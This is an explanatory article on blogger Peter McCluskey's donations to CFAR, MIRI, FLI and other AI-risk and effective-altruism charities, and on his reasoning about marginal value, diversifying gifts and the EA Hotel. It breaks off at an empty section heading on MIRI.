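# Peter McCluskey's donation posts on CFAR, MIRI and other AI safety charities

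## Who is Peter McCluskey, and what has he published about his donations?

Peter McCluskey is a stock market speculator who writes the Bayesian Investor blog. In a handful of blog posts and forum comments, he has explained which charities he funds and why. Much of this writing concerns the fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, could lead to human extinction. The groups he has assessed include the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops meant to improve how people reason and decide, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In *How much Diversity of AGI-Risk Organizations is Optimal?* (2015), he put CFAR's share of his donations at 75 or 80 percent. In *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016), he reported a modest gift to MIRI,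 his first since 2009.

### Investor, blogger and donor

McCluskey bills his blog as the ramblings of a "somewhat libertarian stock market speculator". The *Archives of the Bayesian Investor Blog* go back to January 2005. Book reviews make up the largest part, nearly 300 of them, and politics, AI, health and investing account for most of the rest. He published a post called "AI Risks" in September 2006, years before most of the AI charities he later funded existed. In June 2007 he wrote another under the title "Astronomical Waste". That is also the title of a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which McCluskey recommends to readers who wonder why existential risks matter. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential.)

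He also comments as PeterMcCluskey on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to help others that do the most good per dollar. He describes himself there as long involved in "transhumanist and related communities". Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities, and several of his older donations went to transhumanist causes.

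He recalls that during what he calls the tech stock bubble of 1984, he was reluctant to admit that success in a rising market did not mean he could handle every market. More recently, in *All of PeterMcCluskey's Comments + Replies*, he describes using futures contracts to bet that US interest rates would rise around 2030. He expects the strongest economic effects of AI to come later rather than sooner. He has also said that he used to give economic growth a fairly high priority, but gives it much less now that growth above 10 percent a year seems to him almost inevitable.

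McCluskey has also done some angel investing. At first he tried to fund anyone with a good idea. That worked poorly, he writes, so he began to look for signs of unusual competence in founders, though he still has little reason to think he is good at it. He treats young charities in much the same way. From 2003 he gave to the Methuselah Mouse Prize, which rewards research on ageing. Its champion, Aubrey de Grey, then had almost no credentials McCluskey could point to beyond a good speech and a similar paper on a little-known website. McCluskey says he began actively looking for effective charities only after he heard of GiveWell, which rates charities by their results.

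### The organisations he writes about

MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. For much of the next decade it focused on mathematical research into how to build AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. It now puts much of its effort into warning the public and policymakers. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI said its communications team had about seven full-time employees and that it planned to add more. The fundraiser, its first since 2019, raised about $3.4 million including matching funds, against a goal of $6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Further large gifts helped to roughly triple its reserves.

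CFAR began among people connected to MIRI and became a separate nonprofit in 2012. At the end of 2013, its stated goals included a revenue base that could grow, closer ties with effective altruists, and research on whether its techniques and training worked (CFAR, 2013). CFAR largely stopped its standard workshops around 2020 and announced new ones in 2025.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Bostrom's research group at the University of Oxford, which studied existential risks from 2005 until the university closed it in April 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), its counterpart at Cambridge, opened in 2012 and still works on extinction-level threats from AI, biology and other sources. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that began in 2014, became known for funding AI safety research and now also campaigns on AI policy. AI Impacts is a small research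 project on questions such as when AI might reach human level. It is best known for its surveys of AI researchers, and it released one covering 2,778 of them in January 2024.

### What he has published, and how often

The list below sets out his datable statements about giving, together with posts whose titles point to the subject.

- 12 April and 25 September 2013: "Charity for Corporations" and "Reinventing Philanthropy", the latter also the title of a book by Eric Friedman on effective giving.
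- 6 December 2015: the last update to a page on his website about his favourite charities.
- 6 December 2015: the post on AGI-risk organisations, with the figure for CFAR and an argument for funding more than one group.
- 27 November 2016: *Doing Good Better* (2016), a review of William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism.
- 22 December 2016: the post on the AI safety field, which ends with the gift to MIRI.
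- 7 June 2018: "The Life You Can Save", also the title of Peter Singer's book on the duty to give.
- 20 December 2018: "Evaluating Donations to Cure Aging".
- Around the end of March 2019: a forum comment on why he had not given to the EA Hotel, a low-cost residence in England for people working on effective altruist projects. A post of 1 April 2019 links to it.
- 13 October 2019: "The Future of Earning to Give". Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income.
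- After 13 May 2026: "Donations". The blog's archive up to that date has no such post, and seven newer posts have since followed it.

Several other forum comments on his giving carry no date. They include his recollection that he began donating to CFAR in early 2013.

McCluskey's donation posts are not a yearly series. The two on AI safety charities came out in successive Decembers, but his posts from December 2017 are about computing trends and thyroid hormones. No title in the archive between October 2019 and May 2026 mentions donations, charity or giving. Other posts may still report donations, since "The AI Safety Landscape" contains one that its title doesn't mention.

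### The charities page

The page from December 2015 is the closest thing McCluskey has published to a general policy on giving. He thinks many charities repeat whatever brings in contributions and accomplish nothing altruistic. He compares them with governments and with companies that face little competition, which he thinks tend to turn into harmful bureaucracies. The underlying problem is that donors may never learn whether the benefit they paid for arrived, because it goes to somebody else, whereas customers who buy a bad product usually find out.

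He therefore tries to fund organisations whose results he can evaluate, and he prefers those too small to have developed much of a bureaucracy that exists to perpetuate itself. He acknowledges that his evaluations are subjective, and would like a measure nearly as objective as the accounts that companies use to report profits. He shows the same concern with results in his review of MacAskill's book the following year, where he credits the book with documenting big differences between charities that look equally plausible on the surface.

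McCluskey then lists eleven charities or groups of charities, roughly in order of the average value of donations to them.

| Place | Charity | Why it interests him | His remarks on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CFAR | Helps people limit the harm from their biases; may influence founders of AI companies | Mildly short of funds, perhaps more so in a few years |
| 2 | FHI | Works to reduce existential risks; persuaded academics and businessmen to worry about AGI | Large grants leave little immediate need |
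| 3 | AI Impacts | Studies AGI questions that other groups are likely to avoid | Probably not short of funds for now |
| 4 | GiveWell's top-rated charities | GiveWell estimates the dollars they need to save one life | He gives them a small fraction of his donations |
| 5 | FLI | Makes grants to many people and groups that study AGI risks | – |
| 6 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Promotes effective altruism | A gift might bring more money to the charities above than giving to them directly |
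| 7 | Brain Preservation Foundation | Supports better ways to preserve brain tissue | Problems other than preservation technique mostly hold progress back |
| 8 | MAPS | Funds trials of therapy with psychedelic drugs | A little more money has a modest chance of helping many people |
| 9 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | Defends freedom online | – |
| 10 | Methuselah Mouse Prize | Rewards results in research on ageing | With $1.4 million in the fund, more money adds less prestige |
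| 11 | Foresight Institute | Educates people about fast technological change, especially nanotechnology | – |

MIRI has no entry. McCluskey mentions it only under FLI, where he says that making grants to many researchers could be better than MIRI's approach because it encourages more variety. CSER is missing too, although he had given it a moderate amount in 2014.

His ranking follows his first rule only loosely. He calls GiveWell's cost of saving a life a better criterion than any other he knows of, but he ranks the charities it favours fourth. He puts CFAR first on evidence he describes as clear but hard to communicate, and he admits he has little idea how to quantify CFAR's value. The most likely explanation is that he considers how much is at stake as well as how well it is measured. His top three are all groups he connects with existential risk, and he notes in the post of the same day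 that researchers in that field get very little feedback. That choice is defensible, but it means he ranks the top charities on his own impressions, where the accountant's standard he hopes for would help most.

McCluskey says that his support for brain preservation is less altruistic than his support for work on existential risk, and that he would feel less urgency about brain preservation if he were young. His contributions to MAPS were small, and he explains in a forum comment that he had not thought of them as effective altruist donations.

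### Average value and marginal value

McCluskey stresses that he ranks charities by the average value of donations, "not marginal" value. Average value is all the good a charity does divided by all the money it receives. Marginal value is the good that the next dollar would do, which can differ widely from the average.

Suppose a research group has $200,000, enough to pay everyone it wants to hire, and does 1,000 units of good, an average of 5 per $1,000. Another $10,000 would mostly sit in the bank and add perhaps 2 units. A second group has $50,000 and does 150 units of good, an average of 3 per $1,000. But it has a capable researcher waiting for a part-time salary, so another $10,000 would add 20 units. The first group ranks higher by average value, and would still do so after receiving the $10,000, since its average would fall only to about 4.8. A donor who wants to do the most good with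 the next $10,000 should nevertheless give it to the second group, where it does ten times as much.

In late 2015, FHI was in roughly the same position as the first group. McCluskey thought highly of its influence but saw little immediate need for donations from ordinary people. AI Impacts, one place lower on his list, did not seem short of money either. Somebody who worked down the list from the top would therefore have sent second and third gifts to organisations that, by his account, could do little with them at the time. The two measures roughly agreed for CFAR, which he thought was both the best on average and somewhat short of funds.

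McCluskey applied the same reasoning to his own donations to the Methuselah Mouse Prize, which he made from 2003 until about 2008. A prize attracts researchers partly through its prestige, and early donations can raise that prestige a good deal. By late 2015, the fund held $1.4 million, and he expected a further donation to matter less than it would have a decade earlier. He gives this as one of his reasons for stopping. He also stopped because there was no longer a simple way to give to the prize specifically, and because the charities higher on his list had come to seem more important.

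## Why did most of his money go to CFAR?

McCluskey gave most of his donations to CFAR because he thought its workshops could improve the judgement of a few people with unusual influence over AI. When he began donating, he had little evidence that the workshops worked, and he relied mainly on his opinion of Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders. Some of what he hoped for happened, but Salamon's later account of those years gives reasons to doubt that CFAR did much to reach the AI researchers he most wanted it to attract. CFAR no longer designs its workshops to help with AI safety.

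### A bet on Anna Salamon

McCluskey began giving to CFAR in early 2013, and it eventually received his largest donations. He calls its record at that time "rather weak" and says hardly anyone knew of it apart from people who had attended a workshop. He based his decision to donate largely on his impressions of Salamon, whom he had met for reasons that had little to do with effective altruism.

Salamon had worked on AI risk since 2008, when by her estimate the whole field had perhaps five full-time workers. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), a fundraising post, she recalls taking up CFAR at the suggestion of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. She wanted to provide a community where people who worried about AI would feel less cut off from everyone around them.

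In December 2015, CFAR was receiving 75 or 80 percent of McCluskey's donations. He had gone back and forth on whether it faced diminishing returns, with each further dollar doing less good than the one before. He had the impression that CFAR got barely enough money to hire the employees it considered important. If so, another gift might well have paid for an employee, which is a decent argument for giving CFAR such a large share. He published the percentage without a total, so readers can't tell how much CFAR received from him each year.

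McCluskey compared CFAR with at least one group that had similar aims, OAK, which intends to train people who are likely to have an important effect on AI, and to make them kinder. He attended a two-day OAK retreat and found it professionally run, but he expected it mainly to make people happier, and to change their behaviour less than CFAR did. He considered giving to OAK as an effective altruist charity but decided it fell a little short.

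### How a workshop might reduce the risk from AI

McCluskey argues that CFAR attracts people who may go on to found an AI company or a safety group, or who already do AI research, and that its workshops help some of them notice mistakes in their own reasoning. In his view, a few then make a better decision at an important moment. For example, one might take seriously a danger they would otherwise have dismissed, and another might abandon a research plan that rests on a false assumption. If a small number of organisations end up shaping AGI, one such decision could be worth more than all the ordinary benefits of the workshops combined.

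In the 2015 post, he wrote that CFAR makes people who might start either kind of organisation more effective. In a forum comment, he said his main reason for donating was the chance to improve the rationality of people who might influence existential risks. He specifically included mainstream AI researchers with no interest in effective altruism or the rationality community (the loose network of people around CFAR and the forum LessWrong who try to reason better).

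Safety organisations would probably struggle to reach those researchers. Somebody who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to apply for a job at MIRI, but might accept a free place at a workshop on making decisions. McCluskey therefore thought it important that CFAR could offer free workshops, and he did not want it to depend on participants' fees. At one stage, though, CFAR charged about $3,900 for a workshop. Salamon says much of the fee income came from effective altruists, who were less put off by the price because they saw it as a cost of doing good.

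In a comment written no later than 30 December 2019, McCluskey said that CFAR did nearly all of its work for its effects on people likely to influence AI. As a donor, he didn't distinguish much between types of workshop. He doubted that CFAR could predict which people would end up working on AI, and thought it shouldn't try to admit only those who seemed most likely to.

The weak point in McCluskey's argument is the step from better reasoning to safer AI. Making the founder of a safety group more effective probably helps, but a more effective founder of an AI company may build dangerous systems sooner. His case is strongest if developers take risks mainly because they reason badly, and weaker if they see the risks clearly but go ahead because they expect to profit or fear that a rival will get there first. Salamon now writes of the rationalist community's "tendency to enable AI companies",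 and only hopes that CFAR's new culture might help with it.

### What the early workshops got wrong

By McCluskey's account, CFAR focused in 2012 on making effective altruists fluent in Bayesian reasoning, a method for adjusting the strength of a belief as evidence comes in. More generally, it taught people to follow the advice in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think. CFAR's staff noticed that these lessons changed very little, and over a long period of experimenting they dropped much of the curriculum.

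He thinks the original approach was poor at finding the choices that mattered most. Participants would become more rational about flossing their teeth, but rarely noticed how little they achieved by arguing at length with strangers on the internet. Noticing that often meant asking embarrassing questions about their motives, and sometimes accepting that they were less virtuous than they had assumed. He blames a fashion in academic research that prioritised provably irrational behaviour over the behaviour that did the most harm.

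CFAR also ran a randomised controlled trial of its training, and McCluskey calls the results disappointing. He doubts the trial was the main reason for the new curriculum, which he attributes to a subjective impression among staff that they weren't getting good enough results to save the world. He brought up the episode in a discussion about whether effective altruist organisations ever reach negative conclusions about their own work. He thinks people who discovered CFAR after about 2014 tend to underestimate how wrong its first strategies were.

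McCluskey's first donations, in early 2013, went to CFAR when it was teaching material he later judged largely mistaken. But he had backed Salamon more than any particular classes, and the team's willingness to drop a failing curriculum is some evidence that he chose well. The new curriculum was harder to test. McCluskey says CFAR has documented its successes poorly, partly because it prioritised changes that are hard to measure. That may have been the right choice, but it gave donors less evidence to judge CFAR by, just after the measurable results had been disappointing.

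A disappointing trial is weaker evidence against McCluskey's argument than it might seem, because he was betting on rare successes. Suppose one guest in 500 starts an important organisation and would not have done so without CFAR. Salamon says about 1,900 people attended a CFAR programme of four and a half days or longer, so roughly four of them would have started such an organisation. A trial that sent 50 people to a workshop would have only about a 10 percent chance of including even one. It could measure whether the typical guest benefited, but that was never McCluskey's main reason for donating.

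### The argument over CFAR's track record

Oliver Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within effective altruism, when it recommended funding CFAR in 2019. In its *April 2019 grant recommendations*, the fund proposed an unrestricted $150,000 for CFAR, the largest of 23 grants and three times what it proposed for MIRI. For the third quarter, it recommended another $150,000 to help promising people reason better and find high-impact work. It did not pay the second grant, and listed CFAR among applicants that had found other money or changed their plans.

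McCluskey objected that Habryka's analysis of CFAR focused on its track record, because he thought most of CFAR's expected value lay in possible results that a track record doesn't measure. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe can therefore outweigh a near-certainty of helping a few hundred people plan their careers, even though the track record will almost always show only the careers. Habryka's fund twice recommended CFAR for money that year, so the two men seem to have disagreed more about what should justify a grant than about whether CFAR deserved one.

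McCluskey's reply is logically sound, and donors who insisted on a track record would never fund anything new, but almost any charity could make the same reply. It is convincing only if CFAR's work also produced some visible signs of progress, such as the right people attending, or alumni who can name an important decision they made differently.

The best such sign is the founding of FLI. McCluskey wrote in 2015 that CFAR had played a "hard-to-quantify role" in starting it. Salamon likewise says that some guests drawn in by CFAR's classes went on to co-found FLI or work at MIRI. Neither account shows that these people would otherwise have done something less useful. Many guests already cared about AI risk when they arrived, and some might have ended up doing the same work without a workshop. Still, a new organisation devoted to AGI risk is the kind of result McCluskey predicted.

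There is much less evidence that CFAR influenced the mainstream researchers McCluskey hoped it would. Salamon says that at the old workshops she most valued guests who had mathematical or programming talent, thought in ways similar to MIRI's and might do good safety research, and guests who were likely to donate, organise alumni or spread CFAR's culture. She says she was too tired to take much interest in people whose skills or research habits might have broadened CFAR's horizons, and she thinks this made the alumni community narrower. An AI researcher with no interest in effective altruism would not have fitted easily into either group. Some researchers of this kind may still have attended and benefited, since Salamon is describing whom she paid attention to, not whom CFAR admitted.

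Salamon also casts doubt on how much donors could learn from CFAR at the time. When someone publicly suggested a better way to run it, she felt she had to change course, refute them or prevent more such criticism. One way to prevent it was to withhold information about how CFAR worked. McCluskey had some protection against this, since he formed his opinion of Salamon outside any appeal for money. But he depended far more on what CFAR chose to share when judging what its workshops achieved than when judging her ability.

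His reply to Habryka would be much weaker if hardly any past guests later held influential positions in AI, or if those who did had already planned their careers before they came. It would also be much weaker if interviews with influential alumni turned up no decision that a workshop had changed, or showed that CFAR's main effect was to supply talented staff to companies racing to build AGI. In that last case, his donations could have done harm. In 2013 it was reasonable to say that the important results were still to come, but even the last guests of the old workshops have now had about six years to produce them.

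The first gifts look like a reasonable gamble on a small organisation with a capable founder. The 75 or 80 percent share is harder to defend. By late 2015 CFAR could cite FLI as evidence of its impact, but McCluskey was still relying mostly on impressions that nobody else could check.

### CFAR since 2020

After about five years of what it calls hibernation, CFAR announced in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that it would run two pilot workshops, in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. It also asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", so that its name would no longer imply it was the only one. Roughly two thirds of the new workshop comes from the old classes. Most of the rest is meant to help participants use the techniques without overriding their own judgement.

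The larger change is in CFAR's purpose. Salamon says it no longer works backwards from a goal such as recruiting people to AI safety or improving AI policy. She writes that from 2012 to 2020, a large majority of its donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they believed it would help in some other way. She has stopped asking for money on those grounds. She now invites people to come if the workshops interest them, and to continue only if they can see the benefits for themselves.

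Most of the people Salamon heard from were enthusiastic about the restart, but Duncan Sabien, who was CFAR's curriculum director for much of his time there between 2015 and 2019, opposed it in strong terms. A guest who flew in from Australia for the 2025 workshop wrote in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* that the classes varied a lot in quality. The guest learned useful skills but joked that, after a day of flights, the trip might still have been a net loss.

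CFAR is short of money. According to its appeal on Manifund, a website where projects raise charitable funding, it received $150,000 in the second quarter of 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on existential risk, and $166,000 in the third quarter from a private donor. Salamon later reported on Manifund that CFAR had missed its fundraising goal but had gone ahead with the January workshop and planned another for September 2026. CFAR's instructors now work very part-time, and it could sell its venue in Bodega Bay, California, to cover a few years of costs. If the new approach can't cover its costs, Salamon plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

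McCluskey still wrote as a CFAR donor in a comment about types of workshop from 2019 or earlier. No post title in the *Archives of the Bayesian Investor Blog* from December 2019 to mid-May 2026 mentions CFAR. He gave mainly because CFAR influenced people who might shape AI, and CFAR no longer asks donors to support it for that reason.

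## Why did he spread his gifts and favour new organisations?

McCluskey thought donors who want to do the most good should normally choose a single charity, but he made an exception for research on AGI risks. He expected research groups to use money less well as they grew, and he feared that a field with few independent groups might waste years on a shared mistake. He gave to CSER and FLI in 2014 for these reasons. These reasons support a varied field more strongly than they support splitting one person's gifts. In practice, he was choosy about which new projects he funded.

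### The rule of one charity

Peter McCluskey wrote his December 2015 post partly in reply to *Should you only donate to one charity?* (2013) by Giving What We Can, which asks its members to pledge a tenth of their income. Giving What We Can argues that somebody who gives $100 to a deworming charity has judged this to be the best use of $100. If they give the next $100 to a malaria charity, either that judgement was wrong or the first gift met the deworming charity's whole need for money. Small gifts almost never do that, so both gifts should go to the same charity.

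Being unsure which charity is better doesn't change this. Giving What We Can compares it to choosing between two lottery tickets, one with a 60 percent chance of winning and the other with 50 percent. The worse ticket might win while the better one loses, but that is no reason to spend part of the money on it.

McCluskey calls the rule a good presumption and thinks most objections to it come from motives other than pure altruism. He has such motives himself, so he follows the rule only roughly. He feels he has to justify giving less than 90 percent of his donations to "tax-deductible nonprofits", by which he presumably means a single one. CFAR's share, 75 or 80 percent, was below that. The main excuse he accepts is diminishing returns.

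Suppose group A does 3 units of good per $1,000 for the first $20,000 it receives and 1 unit per $1,000 after that, while group B always does 2. A donor with $10,000 should give it all to A, which produces 30 units, compared with 25 from an even split and 20 from B alone. A donor with $50,000 should give $20,000 to A and $30,000 to B, which produces 120 units, compared with 100 from B alone and 90 from A alone. The larger donor should split because the gift is big enough to use up A's best opportunities. If other people have already given A $20,000, even the smaller donor should give everything to B.

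The gain from splitting also has to justify the effort of finding B. With $22,000, the donor would get 62 units from A alone and 64 from the best split, a difference that hardly justifies a weekend of research. So McCluskey limits his advice to people who have time to evaluate several organisations and more than a few thousand dollars to give, which he says excludes many people.

When a small donation is split among many charities, processing costs can use up the whole gift. Kaufman (2013), in *Give to multiple charities?*, quotes a former nonprofit worker's story about an elderly man who sent $3 cheques to 75 charities, each of which spent more than $3 on processing the gift. Small donors who want the advantages of a larger gift can pool their money instead. *Concave and convex altruism* gives the work of research as a reason for donor lotteries. If ten people put in $5,000 each and draw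 one of them at random to allocate the whole $50,000, only the winner has to do the research, and the winner has enough money to make it worthwhile.

### Do returns fall in a small research group?

McCluskey was also answering 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities*, which the career advice organisation had published a few weeks earlier. It argues that a charity's fifth employee may well achieve more than its fourth. As a small organisation grows, its staff can specialise, and fixed costs such as legal registration take up a smaller share of the budget. People also find an idea less strange once others have accepted it. Returns fall only later, when the organisation has nearly saturated its market and become too bureaucratic.

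The main example is Giving What We Can, which had about 1,000 members and only five staff. Its membership had roughly doubled in 2014, and it was spending less to gain each new member. 80,000 Hours guessed that donors were putting too much into new projects and too little into helping small ones grow.

McCluskey replied that this reasoning suits charities that market a cause to a wide audience, since they depend on a familiar name and on people following one another. He expected returns for research groups to start falling after two or three people. Founders usually have more influence over important decisions than the people they hire, so a productive group has its most valuable members from the start. Very few people can do the hardest research, so only a small group can consist largely of them.

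He also gave several reasons to expect young charities to be short of money. Donors reasonably prefer charities with evidence of success, which takes time to produce. Donors who would rather judge the founders or the mission need a good explanation of them, and new charities rarely start with an impressive website. New charities are also often bad at raising money until they can afford a specialist. Large grants can take months to arrive, and until then a charity may be unable to hire anyone who needs a salary immediately. Donors could allow for these problems, but McCluskey found effective altruists almost as lazy as everyone else about analysing new charities.

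These points support giving to new groups better than they support his claim about size. If a charity raises money badly until it hires a fundraiser, that hire brings the gain from specialisation that 80,000 Hours described. Research groups also have fixed costs, such as accounts and an office, and a second or third researcher adds little to those costs. McCluskey offers no data for his threshold of two or three people, so it is best treated as an investor's hunch. But a modest gift can do unusual good if it pays a capable researcher's salary while the group waits for a grant, even if the group would later use larger sums just as well.

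### Xanadu and the assumption nobody questions

Young charities in any field may lack money, but McCluskey saw a particular need for new groups in AGI risk because researchers there get little feedback. Someone who studies how to control a machine that doesn't yet exist can spend a career on a useless approach without finding out. McCluskey thought the obvious remedy was for many people and organisations to work on the problem independently.

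McCluskey was most afraid that researchers would put all their effort into scenarios that depended on a false assumption. One possibly false assumption was "foom", the idea that an AI could quickly improve itself far beyond human abilities. He didn't worry much about this one, because influential people had taken both sides and he expected researchers to keep both possibilities in mind. He worried more about assumptions that no prominent person questioned.

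He may have been too relaxed about foom. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* cites Ben Garfinkel's criticism that the classic arguments don't distinguish a sudden jump to AGI from a sudden jump from AGI to superintelligence. If Garfinkel is right, a weak argument survived for years even though prominent people were openly debating the question.

McCluskey's example of a hidden assumption is from Xanadu, the leading attempt in the 1980s to build a worldwide system of linked documents. Its developers assumed that they had to make money. This seemed obvious at the time, partly because hardware was expensive and no internet providers served ordinary people. But hardware costs were falling so predictably that the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler forecast in 1986 that ordinary people would have something like the web within a decade.

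McCluskey finds the political part of the explanation more disturbing. During the cold war, opponents of private property were causing major problems, and he and most people he knew automatically thought about software the way they thought about houses and farms. He says people too young to remember the time before about 1997 will struggle to believe how reluctant others were to imagine that valuable software could be free. A few people did, such as the free software campaigner Richard Stallman, but they were too eccentric to convert many others. McCluskey concludes that people with similarly eccentric views about AGI deserve attention.

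In 2015, McCluskey thought MIRI stood out among AGI-risk groups about as much as Xanadu had in its field. The comparison shows how a leading group can share a mistake with nearly everybody around it, but it isn't evidence that MIRI had done so. His best guess was that researchers had the wrong idea of how intelligence works or how people would build AGI, but he admitted that the assumptions he found suspicious already had moderately prominent critics. He adds in footnotes that the need for profit was probably not the main reason Xanadu accomplished little, and that its developers had much more ambitious goals than the web achieved.

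The analogy has another limit, which follows from McCluskey's own point about feedback. Once the web existed, anyone could try it and see that it worked. If ten groups study AGI risk and one has the right idea, there may be no similar way to see that it is right, and the people who build AGI may back one of the other nine. Having more groups with different approaches makes it more likely that one finds the answer, but does much less to help others recognise it.

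### The gifts to CSER and FLI

McCluskey wrote that he would ideally give to one or two new AGI-risk groups a year. CSER and FLI more or less qualified for a short time in 2014, and he gave moderate amounts to both. Much richer donors followed in 2015. That January, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced that Musk would fund a global research programme run by FLI. In July, FLI awarded £1 million to be shared by CSER and FHI, another group McCluskey followed, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The money came from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker.

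He was uneasy about large grants because he thought they probably encouraged new groups to concentrate on fairly mainstream views. FLI seemed to him too focused on mainstream researchers to have much hope of finding the eccentric ideas he wanted. He thought the short-term effects were probably good, since the field would have more approaches than if MIRI were alone in it, and AI researchers would be less likely to split into hostile tribes over whether AGI is dangerous. But he expected a few dominant funders to support a narrower range of ideas than a larger number of funders would.

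McCluskey was a little surprised that growing interest in the subject hadn't produced more cheap groups with unusual strategies. He asked readers to tell him about any he had missed. He had put off some donations in the hope of finding such groups or helping to create them. A year later he had doubts about new safety groups as well.

Giving What We Can had already answered the appeal to variety. It agrees that people should try many approaches to a big problem, but says this is a reason for variety among charities, which doesn't require each donor to support several. A donor who thinks the field lacks unusual approaches should count that in favour of whichever group would add the most variety, and then give everything to that group.

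This is a good reply, and McCluskey's case for a varied field answers it only if diminishing returns apply. He presumed that his gifts to CSER and FLI were too small for diminishing returns to matter, though they might have been nearly large enough because the two groups needed money so briefly. The timing of the gifts is a better defence. Giving What We Can accepts that donors may switch when they learn something new, and a promising group's temporary shortage of money is useful new information. McCluskey could have supported CSER and FLI during their few months of need and then returned to CFAR without breaking the rule, so long as each dollar went where it would do most good at the time.

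McCluskey also wanted CFAR's alumni to add to the variety, but Salamon preferred guests whose thinking was like MIRI's, so his largest donations may have bought less variety than he intended.

Some arguments for splitting don't depend on the size of the gift. In a reply to Malde (2022), *Against philanthropic diversification*, one commenter points out that a charity with 100 donors giving $1,000 each is less beholden to any of them than a charity with one donor giving $100,000. The commenter adds that individual donors know a good deal about which charities do the best work and pass on more of that knowledge when they give to several.

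McCluskey's worry about dominant funders has become more pressing. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety and gives at least ten times as much as almost any other. One argument made in 2026 for having several funders of that size is that a single programme officer's doubtful judgement can close a charity that has no other funder to turn to. People who work in the same office also tend to miss the same things. Some charities have asked in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan, so its preferences can shape their work before they apply for a grant.

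Having more funders also carries a risk, because when each can act alone, a harmful project can get funded even if only the most optimistic one supports it. A few professional funders could reduce this risk by sharing their assessments, though the more they share, the more alike their decisions may become. Several large funders still seem safer than one, because a single large funder can also make a harmful grant, and no funder of similar size could challenge it. An individual such as McCluskey can't replace a charity's main funder, but he can sometimes keep an unusual group going until another main funder appears.

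### Why he turned down the EA Hotel

McCluskey's enthusiasm for new organisations didn't extend to every group that other funders had passed over. In early 2019, the EA Hotel in Blackpool had about 20 residents and was running out of money. In *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel*, Grue Slinky (2019) asked forum users why they hadn't given. The hotel cost about £6,000 per resident, and Grue Slinky assumed for the sake of discussion that a researcher at an established organisation cost £60,000. The same money could therefore support either one researcher who had met such an organisation's standards or ten who hadn't. Grue Slinky argued that the hotel was the better choice if each resident had more than a 10 percent chance of being as good as the established researcher and the others did no harm.

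McCluskey was moderately confident that the one researcher was a better choice than the other ten, at least if those ten had been picked at random. He thought effective altruism had a much greater need for more people like Bostrom and Drexler than for average effective altruists in charity jobs. He expected many early-stage charity teams to have decent ideas, but thought the top 5 percent would be more than ten times as valuable as the average.

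To illustrate that estimate, suppose the top 5 percent of charities are exactly ten times as valuable as the average, and that the average charity does 1 unit of good per dollar. The top 5 percent then account for half of all the good done, and the rest average only about 0.53 units per dollar. A donor who chooses at random gets 1 unit per dollar, while one who picks a top charity one time in five gets about 2.4. But McCluskey's estimate is a guess, and it is useful only to a donor who can tell which teams are best. Judging by what he says about his angel investing, he had little evidence that he could.

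McCluskey never evaluated the EA Hotel's leaders in detail, because small hints led him to think it wasn't worth his time. One was their emphasis on low rent, which he associated with average and below-average effective altruists. He said that those whose judgement he most respected treated rent as a relatively small issue. Vipul Naik, who gave the hotel £3,200 on 31 March, disagreed in *My Q1 2019 EA Hotel donation* (Naik, 2019). Naik had heard people at every level of success worry about the cost of living, and pointed out that successful people can more easily afford high rents. Naik's argument is stronger, since indifference to rent may reflect somebody's income more than their judgement.

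Naik also argued that institutions might avoid the hotel because a single bad project there could damage their reputations, which left a bigger role for individuals. McCluskey reasoned similarly about groups that large funders overlook. His comment won the prize with 33 votes from forum users, against 21 for its nearest rivals.

McCluskey also feared that donors who fund any charity with a good idea will attract many weak ones, as investors did near the peak of the dot-com bubble. In an undated comment on grift, he writes that donors who notice it become less willing to trust new organisations, and so miss some of the best opportunities.

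McCluskey was unimpressed when another forum user suggested choosing research proposals by lottery. He blamed poor incentives for most of the problems with research funding, and thought that effective altruist organisations didn't yet seem particularly averse to risk or attached to credentials. This was a more favourable view of the field's donors than he had held in 2015. It is also somewhat at odds with his advice to pay attention to eccentrics. A donor who looks for signs of unusual competence, and takes hints from people he already respects, could easily overlook an eccentric like Stallman.

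The hotel survived and now calls itself the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research. In a fundraising appeal in late 2025, the centre reported 66 grantees that year. Among its successes, it claims the most credit for ML4Good, which runs bootcamps. The organisers of ML4Good's British project met at the hotel, and one later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation, which has a grant to run 18 bootcamps. McCluskey expected a few projects to be far better than the rest, so one notable success doesn't refute him. At the time of the appeal, the centre had only about four months of money left and still needed to raise about 90 percent of its projected 2026 budget. It planned to start tracking its alumni's careers for two years after they leave, which would give donors a better basis for comparing alumni with the researchers McCluskey preferred to fund.

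## Why did he give to MIRI again in 2016, and what has he supported since?

McCluskey gave to MIRI in 2016 partly because he thought donors were failing to reward it for getting closer to mainstream AI researchers. He feared that charities would learn to raise money by picking fights. MIRI's accounts support his claim that donations had stalled, but there are simpler explanations than his. Only a little of his later giving is public, including gifts for AI alignment, forecasting, ageing and climate change. MIRI has since wound down most of the research he had doubts about and now campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

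### How AI risk became respectable

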